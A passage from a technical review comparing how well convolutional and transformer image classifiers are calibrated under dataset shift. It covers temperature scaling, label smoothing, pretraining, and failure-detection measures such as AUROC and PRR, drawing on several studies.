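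Pinto and colleagues concluded that no model family was clearly best. ViT-B/16 had the lowest ECE on ordinary ImageNet images, ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-V2, Swin-L on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and Swin-B on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches of ImageNet classes. No family was clearly best at failure detection either.

They also wrote that ECE typically falls as models in a family get larger and more accurate. This is true of all four families on ImageNet-A, but not on every dataset. On ordinary images, ECE rose from 3.5% for the smallest BiT to 9.4% for the largest. On ImageNet-Sketch, larger ConvNeXt models had both higher accuracy, which rose from 48.6% to 52.7%, and higher ECE, which rose from 8.9% to 11.2%.

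Some researchers credit the transformers' results to attention, which lets a network compare distant parts of an image and so might help it learn more reliable features. Pinto and colleagues tested this idea by joining a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that either half was enough to give the right label, and fine-tuning the models on the joined images. They then randomised one half at a time. With random photographs, accuracy stayed between 96% and 100%. With random digits, it dropped to around 50%, which is chance. The transformers, like the convolutional networks, had learned the digit, which was the easier cue, and ignored the photograph. The experiment did not measure calibration, but it gives a reason not to assume that attention by itself makes a model more trustworthy.

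### Differences at equal accuracy

Higher accuracy by itself lowers ECE on hard images, so a fair comparison of families needs models with similar accuracy. Pinto and colleagues report several such pairs. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE, in percent.

| Test images | One model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | BiT-R152x4: 78.2, 9.4 | ViT-B/16: 78.0, 1.4 |
| ImageNet | Swin-B: 84.7, 8.4 | ViT-L/16: 84.4, 1.8 |
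| ImageNet-A | BiT-R50x3: 24.1, 34.5 | ViT-B/16: 24.2, 22.9 |
| ImageNet-A | ConvNeXt-L: 58.2, 7.6 | Swin-L: 59.5, 6.2 |
| ImageNet-R | ConvNeXt-B: 62.5, 2.6 | ViT-L/16: 61.5, 3.1 |
| ImageNet-R | ConvNeXt-L: 64.6, 3.0 | Swin-L: 64.2, 2.1 |

On the shifted images, the calibration of ConvNeXt and the transformers differs by about one point or less at similar accuracy. BiT is much worse calibrated than ViT at the same accuracy, as Minderer and colleagues had found, but part of that gap comes from how the images were resized and cropped. With the preprocessing recommended for each model, the gap at equal accuracy disappears on ImageNet-A and shrinks on the other two sets.

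The largest remaining difference is between two transformers. Although Swin-B and ViT-L/16 have almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, Swin-B's ECE there is more than four times as high. But on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, Swin has the lowest ECE of any family. Knowing that a model is a transformer is therefore not enough to predict its calibration, and good calibration on ordinary images does not guarantee good calibration on hard ones, or the reverse.

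### Pretraining with the architecture held fixed

Pinto and colleagues also tested a few models trained only on ImageNet, which allows a direct comparison of ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. The figures are accuracy followed by ECE, in percent, using the image preparation recommended for each model.

| Model | Pretraining | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
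| ConvNeXt-B | none | 83.7, 3.3 | 35.8, 22.6 | 51.7, 8.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 85.5, 2.9 | 52.6, 8.3 | 62.5, 2.6 |
| Swin-B | none | 83.1, 5.1 | 34.4, 20.4 | 47.2, 8.7 |
| Swin-B | ImageNet-21K | 84.8, 8.5 | 49.9, 8.6 | 59.8, 2.1 |

Pretraining cut ECE on ImageNet-A by 14 points for ConvNeXt-B and 12 for Swin-B. With the same pretraining, the two architectures' ECE differs by at most about 2 points on ImageNet-A and 0.5 on ImageNet-R. On ordinary images, pretraining barely changed ConvNeXt-B's ECE and made Swin-B's worse. That fits the BiT experiment, in which more pretraining data had no consistent effect on ordinary images.

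Most of the calibration improvement on ImageNet-A seems to come from higher accuracy. If ConvNeXt-B was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence (accuracy plus ECE) was about 58% without pretraining and 61% with it, while its accuracy rose by 17 points. The result supports the view that training matters more than architecture, but it also fits the view that calibration improves with accuracy.

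### Crossing architecture with training

Convolutional networks and vision transformers can each be trained with either of two very different recipes, supervised training on labelled images or CLIP-style training on captioned images. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared all four combinations, using networks with 87 to 89 million parameters. Their supervised models were ConvNeXt-B and DeiT III-B/16, which has the architecture of ViT-B/16 but an improved training recipe. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet, and both scored 85.5% on ImageNet. Their CLIP models came from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and were trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Zero-shot, the CLIP ConvNeXt-B scored 66.3% on ImageNet and the CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 67.0%.

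The team then added larger models. The table gives ECE in percent.

| Model | ImageNet, base | ImageNet, large | ImageNet, huge | ImageNet-R, base | ImageNet-R, large | ImageNet-R, huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, supervised | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| ViT, supervised | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| ConvNeXt, CLIP | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 14.1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| ViT, CLIP | 7.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 9.8 |

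Among the base models, switching from supervised to CLIP training raised ECE on ImageNet-R by 11 points for ConvNeXt and 9 for ViT. Switching from ConvNeXt to ViT raised ECE by 1.3 points under supervised training and lowered it by 0.8 under CLIP training. Across all sizes, including a pair of smaller supervised models, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE in six of seven comparisons on each test set, by at most about 2 points.

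The CLIP models were more accurate than the supervised ones on ImageNet-R but had much higher ECE because they were overconfident. This is a clear exception to the rule that more accurate models are better calibrated under shift. Vishniakov and colleagues concluded that the data and the training objective may influence calibration more than architecture does. Their CLIP results differ from those of Minderer and colleagues, probably because Minderer's group used OpenAI's original CLIP models and Vishniakov's used OpenCLIP's. If so, two versions of the same method can differ a good deal in calibration.

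Vishniakov and colleagues wrote that supervised models are better calibrated than CLIP models. This was true on ImageNet-R at every size they tested, but on ordinary ImageNet images only for the base models. The large and huge CLIP models had lower ECE on those images than supervised models of the same size and architecture. These CLIP models were also trained on LAION-2B, which has five times as many images as the LAION-400M dataset used for the base CLIP models, so the improvement could come from the larger network, the larger dataset or both.

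The design doesn't isolate the effect of any single part of training either. The supervised models were trained on labelled images to predict class labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, while the CLIP models were trained on captioned images to match them with text and were not fine-tuned. Any of these differences could have caused the gap on ImageNet-R. The study did not measure calibration on ImageNet-A or apply temperature scaling, which might have reduced the CLIP models' overconfidence.

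### Two recipes for the same transformer

Pinto's group and Vishniakov's group both tested ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 models pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet, but the training recipes differed. Pinto's group used an older ViT, and Vishniakov's group used DeiT III.

| Model | Recipe | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet-R ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | older | 78.0 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
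| ViT-B/16 | DeiT III | 85.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | older | 84.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | DeiT III | 87.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |

The newer recipe made both models more accurate but raised their ECE on ordinary images by about 3 points, more than any difference between ConvNeXt and ViT in Vishniakov's results. On ImageNet-R, the effect was small and went in opposite directions for the two sizes.

Comparing results between papers is risky because the two groups may have prepared the images differently. But both groups also tested ConvNeXt-B, ConvNeXt-L and ConvNeXt-XL (which Vishniakov and colleagues call "Huge"), and their ECEs for these models differ by at most 0.8 points. Differences in method are therefore unlikely to account for the whole 3-point change. It is also hard to say that the ViT architecture is well calibrated, because on ordinary images ConvNeXt-L has a higher ECE than the older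 ViT-L/16 but a lower one than the DeiT III version.

### Many architectures with one recipe

Architecture still matters when the recipe stays the same. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of the networks in NATS-Bench, a public collection of small convolutional networks made by rearranging or resizing the same few components. The study's total of 117,702 networks counts each of 39,234 designs once for CIFAR-10, once for CIFAR-100 and once for a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images.

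When Tao and colleagues widened the layers without changing the training recipe, ECE on the reduced ImageNet rose from 3% to 8%, a difference as large as many of those between model families. On CIFAR-10, width had only a modest effect.

Tao and colleagues also ranked the designs by ECE on each dataset. Designs that were well calibrated on CIFAR-10 were no more likely than others to be well calibrated on the reduced ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the two rankings were negatively correlated. They concluded that people can't choose a well-calibrated architecture for one dataset from results on another, and reached a similar conclusion for 11 vision transformers.

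This is consistent with Minderer and colleagues' finding that rankings on ImageNet carried over to shifted images. They trained each model once and then changed the test images, while Tao and colleagues retrained every architecture on each dataset. Together, the results suggest that calibration is a property of a particular trained model, and that an architecture's effect on it depends on the training data.

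Tao and colleagues found that, for NATS-Bench networks on CIFAR-10, ECE before temperature scaling had almost no correlation with ECE afterwards. Pinto's and Vishniakov's studies rank architectures only by raw ECE, so their rankings might change after temperature scaling. The NATS-Bench networks are tiny compared with ConvNeXt or ViT, and Tao and colleagues didn't test them on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R, so the results are more a reason for caution about ranking by raw ECE than evidence about large pretrained models.

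### Separating architecture from recipe

Comparisons of released models leave several possible causes tangled together:

- **Augmentation and label smoothing.** Developers choose these separately for each model. Label smoothing lowers a model's confidence, which can reduce ECE on hard images and raise it on easy ones.
- **Resolution.** In Pinto and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning ViT-L/16 on 384-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 46.4% to 63.1% and cut its ECE from 12.6% to 6.1%. At that resolution, its ECE was slightly lower than that of ConvNeXt-L, which was 7.0%.
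- **Pretraining data.** Models can differ in the number of images, in what the images show and in whether they come with labels or captions.

Training every architecture in the same way can favour one of them. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong et al., 2021) trained 49 architectures with the same augmentation and number of epochs, but had to use a different optimiser for the transformers, which fail to train with the one that suits convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% on ImageNet with this shared recipe, compared with 75.1% with one designed for transformers.

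The benefit of a training ingredient also depends on the architecture. ImageNet-21K pretraining raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.1% to 8.1%, but raised ViT-B/16's from 3.8% to 23.1%. Tang and colleagues did not measure calibration, but calibration error on ImageNet-A depends heavily on accuracy, so the effect of pretraining on calibration would probably also depend on the architecture.

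A better experiment would train a ResNet, a ConvNeXt, a ViT and a Swin several times each, with a shared recipe and with a recipe tuned for each architecture. It would add or remove label smoothing, strong augmentation and pretraining one at a time, and keep the resolution fixed. It would then measure accuracy and ECE on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, before and after temperature scaling fitted on ordinary images. If a ResNet with ConvNeXt's recipe were as well calibrated as ConvNeXt, the recipe would be the main cause. If the ResNet stayed worse calibrated at equal accuracy under every recipe, the main cause would be the architecture.

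*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers part of this design. The team trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks, including photographs of animals, chest X-rays and images of tissue samples, and tested each on realistic shifts such as a different hospital scanner. Some classifiers started from random parameters and used one of six architectures, including ResNets, a ConvNeXt and a ViT. Others started from large pretrained models such as CLIP and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. For every combination, the team tried five training losses, including cross-entropy (also called negative log-likelihood) and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation, which rewards a network for spreading its probability over more classes.

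For models trained from scratch and not recalibrated, this combined loss gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two of the photograph tasks, it halved the ECE of ordinary training. It often worsened calibration on images like the training images, as expected from a method that lowers confidence everywhere. After post-hoc recalibration, no loss was consistently better than cross-entropy. Minderer and colleagues had found that label smoothing worsened EfficientNet-B4's calibration even after temperature scaling, but they tested one network on artificially damaged images, so the result may not generalize.

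The benefit of pretraining was more durable. Under shift, classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, whichever recalibration method the team used. A further test indicated that pretraining, not the models' larger size, was the cause. Within a training recipe, then, the choice of loss mostly shifts confidence up or down, which later recalibration can largely undo, while pretraining improves calibration in ways that recalibration does not replace.

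*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) reports lower calibration error, measured without bins, for a ViT than for a ResNet at every brightness level of 1,000 ImageNet images. Like older comparisons, it pairs a transformer with an older kind of convolutional network, so it can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training recipe. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) instead varies the optimiser, studying one that seeks parameter values whose neighbours also give a low loss. A ResNet-18 trained with it on CIFAR-10 generalised much better to shifted images than the same network trained with the usual optimiser.

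Roschewitz and colleagues did not test on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R. Their nearest equivalent to ImageNet-R is DomainNet, where they trained models on photographs and tested them on other types of image. They averaged their main results over architectures, so these results show that pretraining helps calibration, but not whether it helps a ResNet as much as a transformer.

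## The view that good calibration under shift is two errors cancelling

Roschewitz and colleagues found that the training loss with the best calibration on shifted images often gave worse calibration on ordinary ones, because it lowered confidence everywhere. Underconfidence could also explain why some large pretrained models look well calibrated on hard photographs. If a model is underconfident on ordinary images, its accuracy can fall to match its confidence as images get harder, before the model becomes overconfident. ECE is low at that point, even though confidence fell much less than accuracy did.

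In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) reported this pattern in ConvNeXt and two recent vision transformers. They also found that recalibrating these models on ordinary images can make their confidence less reliable on hard ones.

### How the errors cancel

The mechanism is easiest to see in the signed confidence gap, or confidence minus accuracy. When a model goes from ordinary to shifted images, both quantities usually drop, and the gap changes by the difference between the two drops:

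$$\text{gap}_{\text{shifted}} = \text{gap}_{\text{ordinary}} + (\text{drop in accuracy} - \text{drop in confidence})$$

Accuracy usually drops more than confidence, so the gap moves upwards, towards overconfidence. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Model | Ordinary images: confidence, accuracy, gap | Shifted images: confidence, accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 77, 86, −9 | 61, 60, +1 |
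| After recalibration on ordinary images | 86, 86, 0 | 70, 60, +10 |

The model as trained is underconfident by 9 points on ordinary images. On the shifted images, its accuracy drops by 26 points but its confidence drops by only 16, and this 10-point difference leaves it overconfident by 1 point. Recalibration raises confidence by 9 points and removes the error on ordinary images. The recalibrated model is then overconfident by 10 points on the shifted images, because the original underconfidence no longer offsets the effect of the shift.

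Real models don't follow this arithmetic exactly. A gap of +1 can hide a large ECE, because errors of opposite sign cancel in it.

Temperature scaling also doesn't add the same number of points to every confidence. Suppose a model gives its top class 61%, and a temperature of 2/3 sharpens its probabilities. The confidence rises to 66% if one other class has the remaining 39%, but to 85% if nine classes share it equally. A temperature that adds a few points on ordinary images may therefore add many more on images where the model spreads the remaining probability over many classes.

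### Three older and three newer models

Hekler and colleagues compared six released models, of which they called three traditional and three current-generation.

| Model | Type | Pretraining | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | none | older |
| Swin-S3-B | transformer | none | older |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | ImageNet-21K | older |
| BEiT-B/16 | transformer | ImageNet-22K, first without labels | newer |
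| EVA-S/14 | transformer | ImageNet-22K, without labels | newer |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | ImageNet-22K | newer |

ImageNet-22K is another name for ImageNet-21K. BEiT and EVA were first trained with masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. All the models were then trained on ImageNet itself. The team fitted the recalibration methods on a random 10% of the ImageNet validation images and tested on the rest. They computed ECE with 15 bins, each holding the same number of predictions.

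On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer models were more accurate but had higher ECE. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for ViT. (Pinto's and Vishniakov's groups measured an ECE of only 2.5% to 2.9% for ConvNeXt-B.) Reliability diagrams showed that the newer models were underconfident.

Hekler and colleagues saw this as contradicting Minderer and colleagues, who had found that accuracy and calibration improved together. Much of the conflict disappears after temperature scaling, which cut ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for ViT, so that the more accurate model was also the better calibrated. ConvNeXt's high raw ECE was therefore mostly general underconfidence, which a single temperature could correct on ordinary images.

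The team then tested the models on ImageNet-C, which has 19 types of artificial corruption at five severities. The older models' ECE rose steadily with severity. The newer models also lost accuracy as severity rose, but their ECE fell, as the cancellation account predicts for models that start out underconfident.

On the new photographs of ImageNet-V2, ECE also fell for the newer models, by 2.2 to 3.7 points, and rose for the older ones, by 1.6 to 5.1 points. These changes don't make the newer models better calibrated than the older ones. If each model's change was within the range for its group, ECE on ImageNet-V2 was between 5.7% and 7.2% for ConvNeXt, a newer model, and between 5.4% and 8.9% for ViT, an older one. The two probably ended up close together.

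The two groups differed more clearly on ImageNet-A. The older models' calibration got much worse, while the newer models' ECE stayed about the same as on ordinary images, and ConvNeXt's fell slightly. Hekler and colleagues plotted these results but did not give the values. Their captions for ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A give the two groups opposite colours, but they state clearly in the text which models did well. ResNet-50 was at a particular disadvantage because Hendrycks and colleagues chose ImageNet-A photographs that fooled networks of that design.

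Cancellation does not explain the whole difference between the groups. The newer models started with a lower gap between confidence and accuracy, but their gap also grew only slightly as the shift increased, while the older models' gap grew a great deal. The newer models' gap may have grown less partly because they are more accurate on hard images, since a model that loses less accuracy needs to lower its confidence less.

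### When recalibration on ImageNet made things worse

If a model's low ECE on hard images depends on its underconfidence on ordinary ones, correcting the underconfidence should raise its ECE on the hard images. Hekler and colleagues tested this with four correction methods, all fitted on ordinary ImageNet images. Two were temperature scaling and ensemble temperature scaling, which mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original and uniform ones. The other two, isotonic regression and splines, are more flexible and fit a curve from raw to corrected confidence.

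On ordinary images, the two flexible methods gave the lowest ECE for every model. Their advantage shrank as the shift grew, and the two temperature methods did better for ViT at the highest severity of ImageNet-C.

The results for EVA support the cancellation account most clearly. All four correction methods raised EVA's ECE at severities 4 and 5 of ImageNet-C. Temperature scaling raised it by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5. Correction also raised EVA's ECE on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is mild.

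ConvNeXt tolerated more shift. Recalibration lowered its ECE substantially on ImageNet-V2 but raised it on ImageNet-A. Recalibration helped ResNet and ViT on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A. That also fits the account, because these models were overconfident everywhere, so lowering their confidence was the right correction. Swin's ECE barely changed with any method on any test set, which Hekler and colleagues suggested might be due to its design.

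After recalibration, the newer models still had lower ECE than the older models, even under severe shift. So their confidence was more robust, though by a smaller margin than their uncorrected results suggest.

Hekler and colleagues recommended ConvNeXt for applications that need reliable confidence, and temperature scaling to fix its underconfidence on ordinary images. This is good advice for users who expect ordinary photographs or mild shifts. But their own results suggest that users who expect images like those in ImageNet-A would do better to leave ConvNeXt uncorrected and accept underconfidence on ordinary images. A temperature fitted to a zero-shot image-text model such as CLIP may carry over differently, since the six models discussed here were all trained to predict ImageNet's labels.

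Recalibration raised ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-A, which is hard to explain if it added the same amount of confidence there as on ordinary images. Before recalibration, the reliability diagrams showed that ConvNeXt was underconfident even under severe shift, and its ECE on ImageNet-A was slightly below the 9.4% it had on ordinary images. Adding about 9 points of confidence, as recalibration did on ordinary images, would have removed most of that error. The correction on ImageNet-A was therefore probably much larger, enough to turn underconfidence into a larger overconfidence. That could happen if, on hard images, ConvNeXt spreads the probability outside its top class over many classes, as in the example of nine classes sharing 39%.

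Other researchers can check this explanation by calculating each model's signed gap before and after correction. *Data for "Beyond Overconfidence"* (2025) provides the models' raw scores and the true labels for ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A.

### Why the newer models are underconfident

Hekler and colleagues did not identify the cause of the underconfidence, but suggested it could be the architecture, the size and variety of the pretraining data, or training methods such as augmentation and regularisation. Separating these factors would require training many large models while changing one factor at a time, which they said was beyond the scope of their study.

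The team also took a ResNet, a ViT, a ConvNeXt and a BEiT pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on four kinds of medical image: breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans, in datasets of 780 to about 109,000 images. They also tested the models on skin photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage. ECE now rose with classification error for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT.

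Because the same architectures no longer showed falling ECE, Hekler and colleagues concluded that the earlier pattern came from training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images. The inference is reasonable, but the medical tests changed the images, the number of classes and the fine-tuning procedure at once, so they can't show which part of the original training made the models underconfident.

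Label smoothing is one plausible cause. It replaces the usual target $\mathbf{y}$, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class, with

$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{y} + \frac{\lambda}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. With 1,000 classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, the target for the true class is 0.9001. The training loss is then lowest when the network gives the true class about 90%, and higher confidence increases the loss. A network that classified every training image correctly and reached this minimum would have 90% confidence and 100% accuracy, a signed gap of −10 points. On new images its accuracy would be lower, so the gap would be smaller or might even be positive.

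Mixup works in a similar way. It trains the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, so the network learns to be less certain on blended images. If this carries over to ordinary photographs, the network will be underconfident on them. Hekler and colleagues cite CutMix, a relative of mixup that pastes part of one image into another, among the recent regularisation methods. But they tested models that were already trained and did not vary either technique, so their results don't show how much of the underconfidence blending causes.

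### Evidence from 420 models

The 420-model study by Roschewitz and colleagues gives better evidence on label smoothing, because the team changed the loss while keeping the rest of the training the same. Its eight tasks, four with everyday or wildlife pictures and four with medical images, did not include ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R or ObjectNet.

| Dataset | Training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
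| Living17, Entity30 | photographs in 17 or 30 broad classes | other subgroups of the same classes |
| iCam | wildlife pictures in 182 classes | pictures from other locations |
| DomainNet | photographs in 345 classes | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, sketches |
| CameLyon | tissue samples from three hospitals | samples from two other hospitals, stained differently |
| CXR | chest X-rays from one collection | X-rays from another collection, with different scanners and patients |
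| RETINA | eye photographs from one collection | two collections from other places, with different equipment |
| EMBED | mammograms from one scanner | mammograms from other scanners, and another type of image from the same one |

Label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation gave the best uncorrected calibration under shift, and did so more consistently than either method alone. All the losses gave similar accuracy, so the combined loss must have improved calibration by changing the confidence.

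The advantage of the combined loss disappeared once the team recalibrated the models on ordinary images. One would expect this if label smoothing had helped mainly by lowering confidence, because recalibration raises it again.

The benefit of pretraining, by contrast, remained after recalibration, so it did not depend on underconfidence on ordinary images. To rule out model size as the cause, the team compared a ViT-B trained from scratch with one that started from DINOv2, and the pretrained model was better calibrated. Among models trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated.

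### Lowering confidence on purpose

Roschewitz and colleagues also tested a way to make temperature scaling work better under shift. They added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the held-out images used to fit the temperature, and set the target for each texture image to an equal probability for every class. Flatter probabilities reduce the loss on these images, so the fitted temperature rises. They found that about one texture image for every ten ordinary ones worked well.

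For single models, this gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, regardless of the training loss. It also worked for medical images, although they don't resemble textures. In some cases, ECE on ordinary images rose substantially.

This result is strong evidence that cancellation can make a model look well calibrated under shift. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so fitting it on the texture images can't give the model any information about which photographs are hard. It can only raise the temperature, which lowers confidence on every image. That one change reduces ECE on shifted images and increases it on ordinary ones.

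The team also tried energy-based calibration, a more elaborate method that sets a separate temperature for each image from the overall size of its raw scores. Its designers also used texture images to fit it. When Roschewitz and colleagues fitted simpler methods with the same texture images, they found no significant difference between the methods. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the texture images rather than the separate temperatures.

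Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several models, involve a similar trade. The confidence of an average can't be higher than the average confidence of its members, and is lower whenever they disagree on the top class. If one model gives "cat" 80% and another gives "dog" 80%, neither class can get more than 50% in the average. Averaging tends to lower confidence and usually raises accuracy, so the signed gap falls.

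Roschewitz and colleagues recalibrated ensembles of three models, either by recalibrating each model before averaging or by recalibrating the averaged output. The first method gave better calibration on shifted images, and the second gave better calibration on ordinary images in five of the eight tasks. This is consistent with cancellation, because recalibrating after averaging removes the underconfidence that averaging creates, while recalibrating before averaging leaves it in place.

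Texture images often made ensembles worse calibrated, on both ordinary and shifted images. The team did not test why. Averaging may have already lowered confidence about as much as the shift required, and the higher temperature may then have lowered it too far. If so, the right amount of underconfidence depends on how hard the shifted images are, which a user can't know in advance.

### A check from satellite images

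*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens on satellite and aerial images to models that start with almost no error to cancel. The study tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, by keeping each one fixed and training a simple linear classifier on its features. On clean images from four datasets, average ECE was 3.4% for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 3.8% for those pretrained on everyday photographs.

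The team then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities. At the middle severity of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Average ECE rose to 40.0% for the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 24.1% for the others. The signed gap was positive for almost every model and grew with severity, a shift towards overconfidence that the cancellation account relies on.

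A temperature fitted on 400 clean images barely changed ECE under the same level of cloud. It rose from 40.0% to 40.3% for the first group and from 24.1% to 25.1% for the second. The models were nearly calibrated on clean images, so the temperature had little to correct and there was no underconfidence to offset the shift.

Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that includes uncertainty about its own fit. This led to the same trade-off, roughly halving the models' overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripling their ECE on clean images, from about 3.6% to 10.8%.

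Satellite images with artificial clouds differ greatly from drawings or oddly placed household objects, and the team did not fine-tune the encoders, so the errors may not be the same size on those other images. One of the 16 encoders was a ConvNeXt-L pretrained on everyday photographs with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Neither Lehmann's group nor Roschewitz's tested its DINO-based classifiers on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R or ObjectNet.

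## The view that a low calibration error still leaves confident mistakes

A model can be wrong at high confidence even when its low calibration error does not come from overconfidence and underconfidence cancelling out. Calibration only compares confidence with accuracy over groups of answers. Catching a model's mistakes requires its wrong answers to get lower confidence than its right ones, which calibration does not guarantee.

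Pinto and colleagues warned in their comparison of convolutional networks and transformers that a model with a low calibration error can still make confident mistakes. They reported that 12 of their 13 models tended to be more confident when wrong than when right on ImageNet-R, although some had an ECE of only about 3%. If that were true, a low ECE on ImageNet-R would give almost no indication of whether a user could catch the errors. The warning is sound in principle, but the ImageNet-R scores are almost certainly wrong, because they conflict with the calibration errors that the team measured for the same models.

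### What calibration allows

Pinto and colleagues illustrate the principle with a classifier that labels every case negative at 70% confidence when 70% of the cases are negative. Like the constant classifier described earlier, it is perfectly calibrated but can't flag any of its mistakes.

Models with more varied confidence have the same problem in a milder form. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 2,000 answers at 95% confidence, about 100 of them are wrong, and those have the same confidence as the correct ones. If only 20 were wrong, the model would be underconfident.

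A low ECE limits the number of confident mistakes. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size, so the wrong answers in any one bin can't exceed the number its confidence implies by more than the ECE times the total number of images. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images, so an ECE of 3.1% allows at most about 930 extra wrong answers in a bin. If a bin held 10,000 answers with an average confidence of 95%, one would expect 500 mistakes, and there could be at most about 1,430.

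Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, give an example in which the better-calibrated model is less useful. Two models predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and always gives 0.95 confidence, so its ECE is zero. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but gives 0.6 confidence when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, so its ECE is 40%. An investor who acts only on model B's 0.6-confidence predictions never loses, while one who follows model A loses 5% of the time and can't tell in advance which predictions are wrong.

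Model A is still the better choice for someone who has to act on every prediction. Galil and colleagues concluded that the right measure depends on the use, and that it is best to look at several measures when no particular use is in mind.

### Measures of failure detection

The most common measure of failure detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one picks a cut-off and counts the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers whose confidence is above it. Moving the cut-off from high to low traces a curve of one share against the other. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

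$$\text{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}})$$

Ties count as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is what random confidence would give. In the earlier example of 100 images, 45 of the 60 answers given at 0.9 confidence were right, as were 20 of the 40 at 0.5, which gives an AUROC of 0.63.

Hendrycks and colleagues plot accuracy against the response rate, the share of images that the classifier answers. This response-rate accuracy curve, and the area under it, AURRA, are closer to what a user experiences. In the same example, accuracy stays at 75% up to a response rate of 60% and then falls to 65%, and AURRA is about 73%.

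Orhan's results showed that AURRA partly measures accuracy. Galil and colleagues make the same objection to the area under the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate instead of accuracy.

Pinto and colleagues wanted a measure that does not favour accurate models, and chose the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which they took from work by Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales. Suppose a user passes images one at a time to a perfect labeller, starting with the model's least confident answers. The error rate over the whole test set falls as the labeller takes on more images. If the order were random, the error rate would fall in a straight line to zero. In the ideal order, the labeller would receive all the wrong answers first. PRR compares the model's order with both:

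$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the straight line and the model's curve}}{\text{area between the straight line and the ideal curve}}$$

A PRR of 1 is ideal, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value means that wrong answers tend to have the higher confidence. Working out the areas shows that PRR is AUROC on a different scale:

$$\text{PRR} = 2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$$

In the example, the PRR is 0.26, or 26%.

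### The PRR results

The table shows PRR in percent for nine of the 13 models. All of them received images prepared in the same standard way.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 68.4 | 58.7 | 54.9 | −25.6 |
| BiT-R101x1 | 69.8 | 60.1 | −0.4 | −25.9 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 67.0 | 59.3 | 92.0 | −46.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 73.4 | 67.4 | 16.0 | −39.9 |
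| ConvNeXt-XL | 74.4 | 69.3 | 36.0 | −19.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.2 | 63.9 | 11.5 | −46.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 76.0 | 69.8 | −10.7 | −34.1 |
| Swin-B | 72.0 | 64.2 | 32.7 | −33.0 |
| Swin-L | 72.9 | 63.5 | 56.5 | 36.5 |

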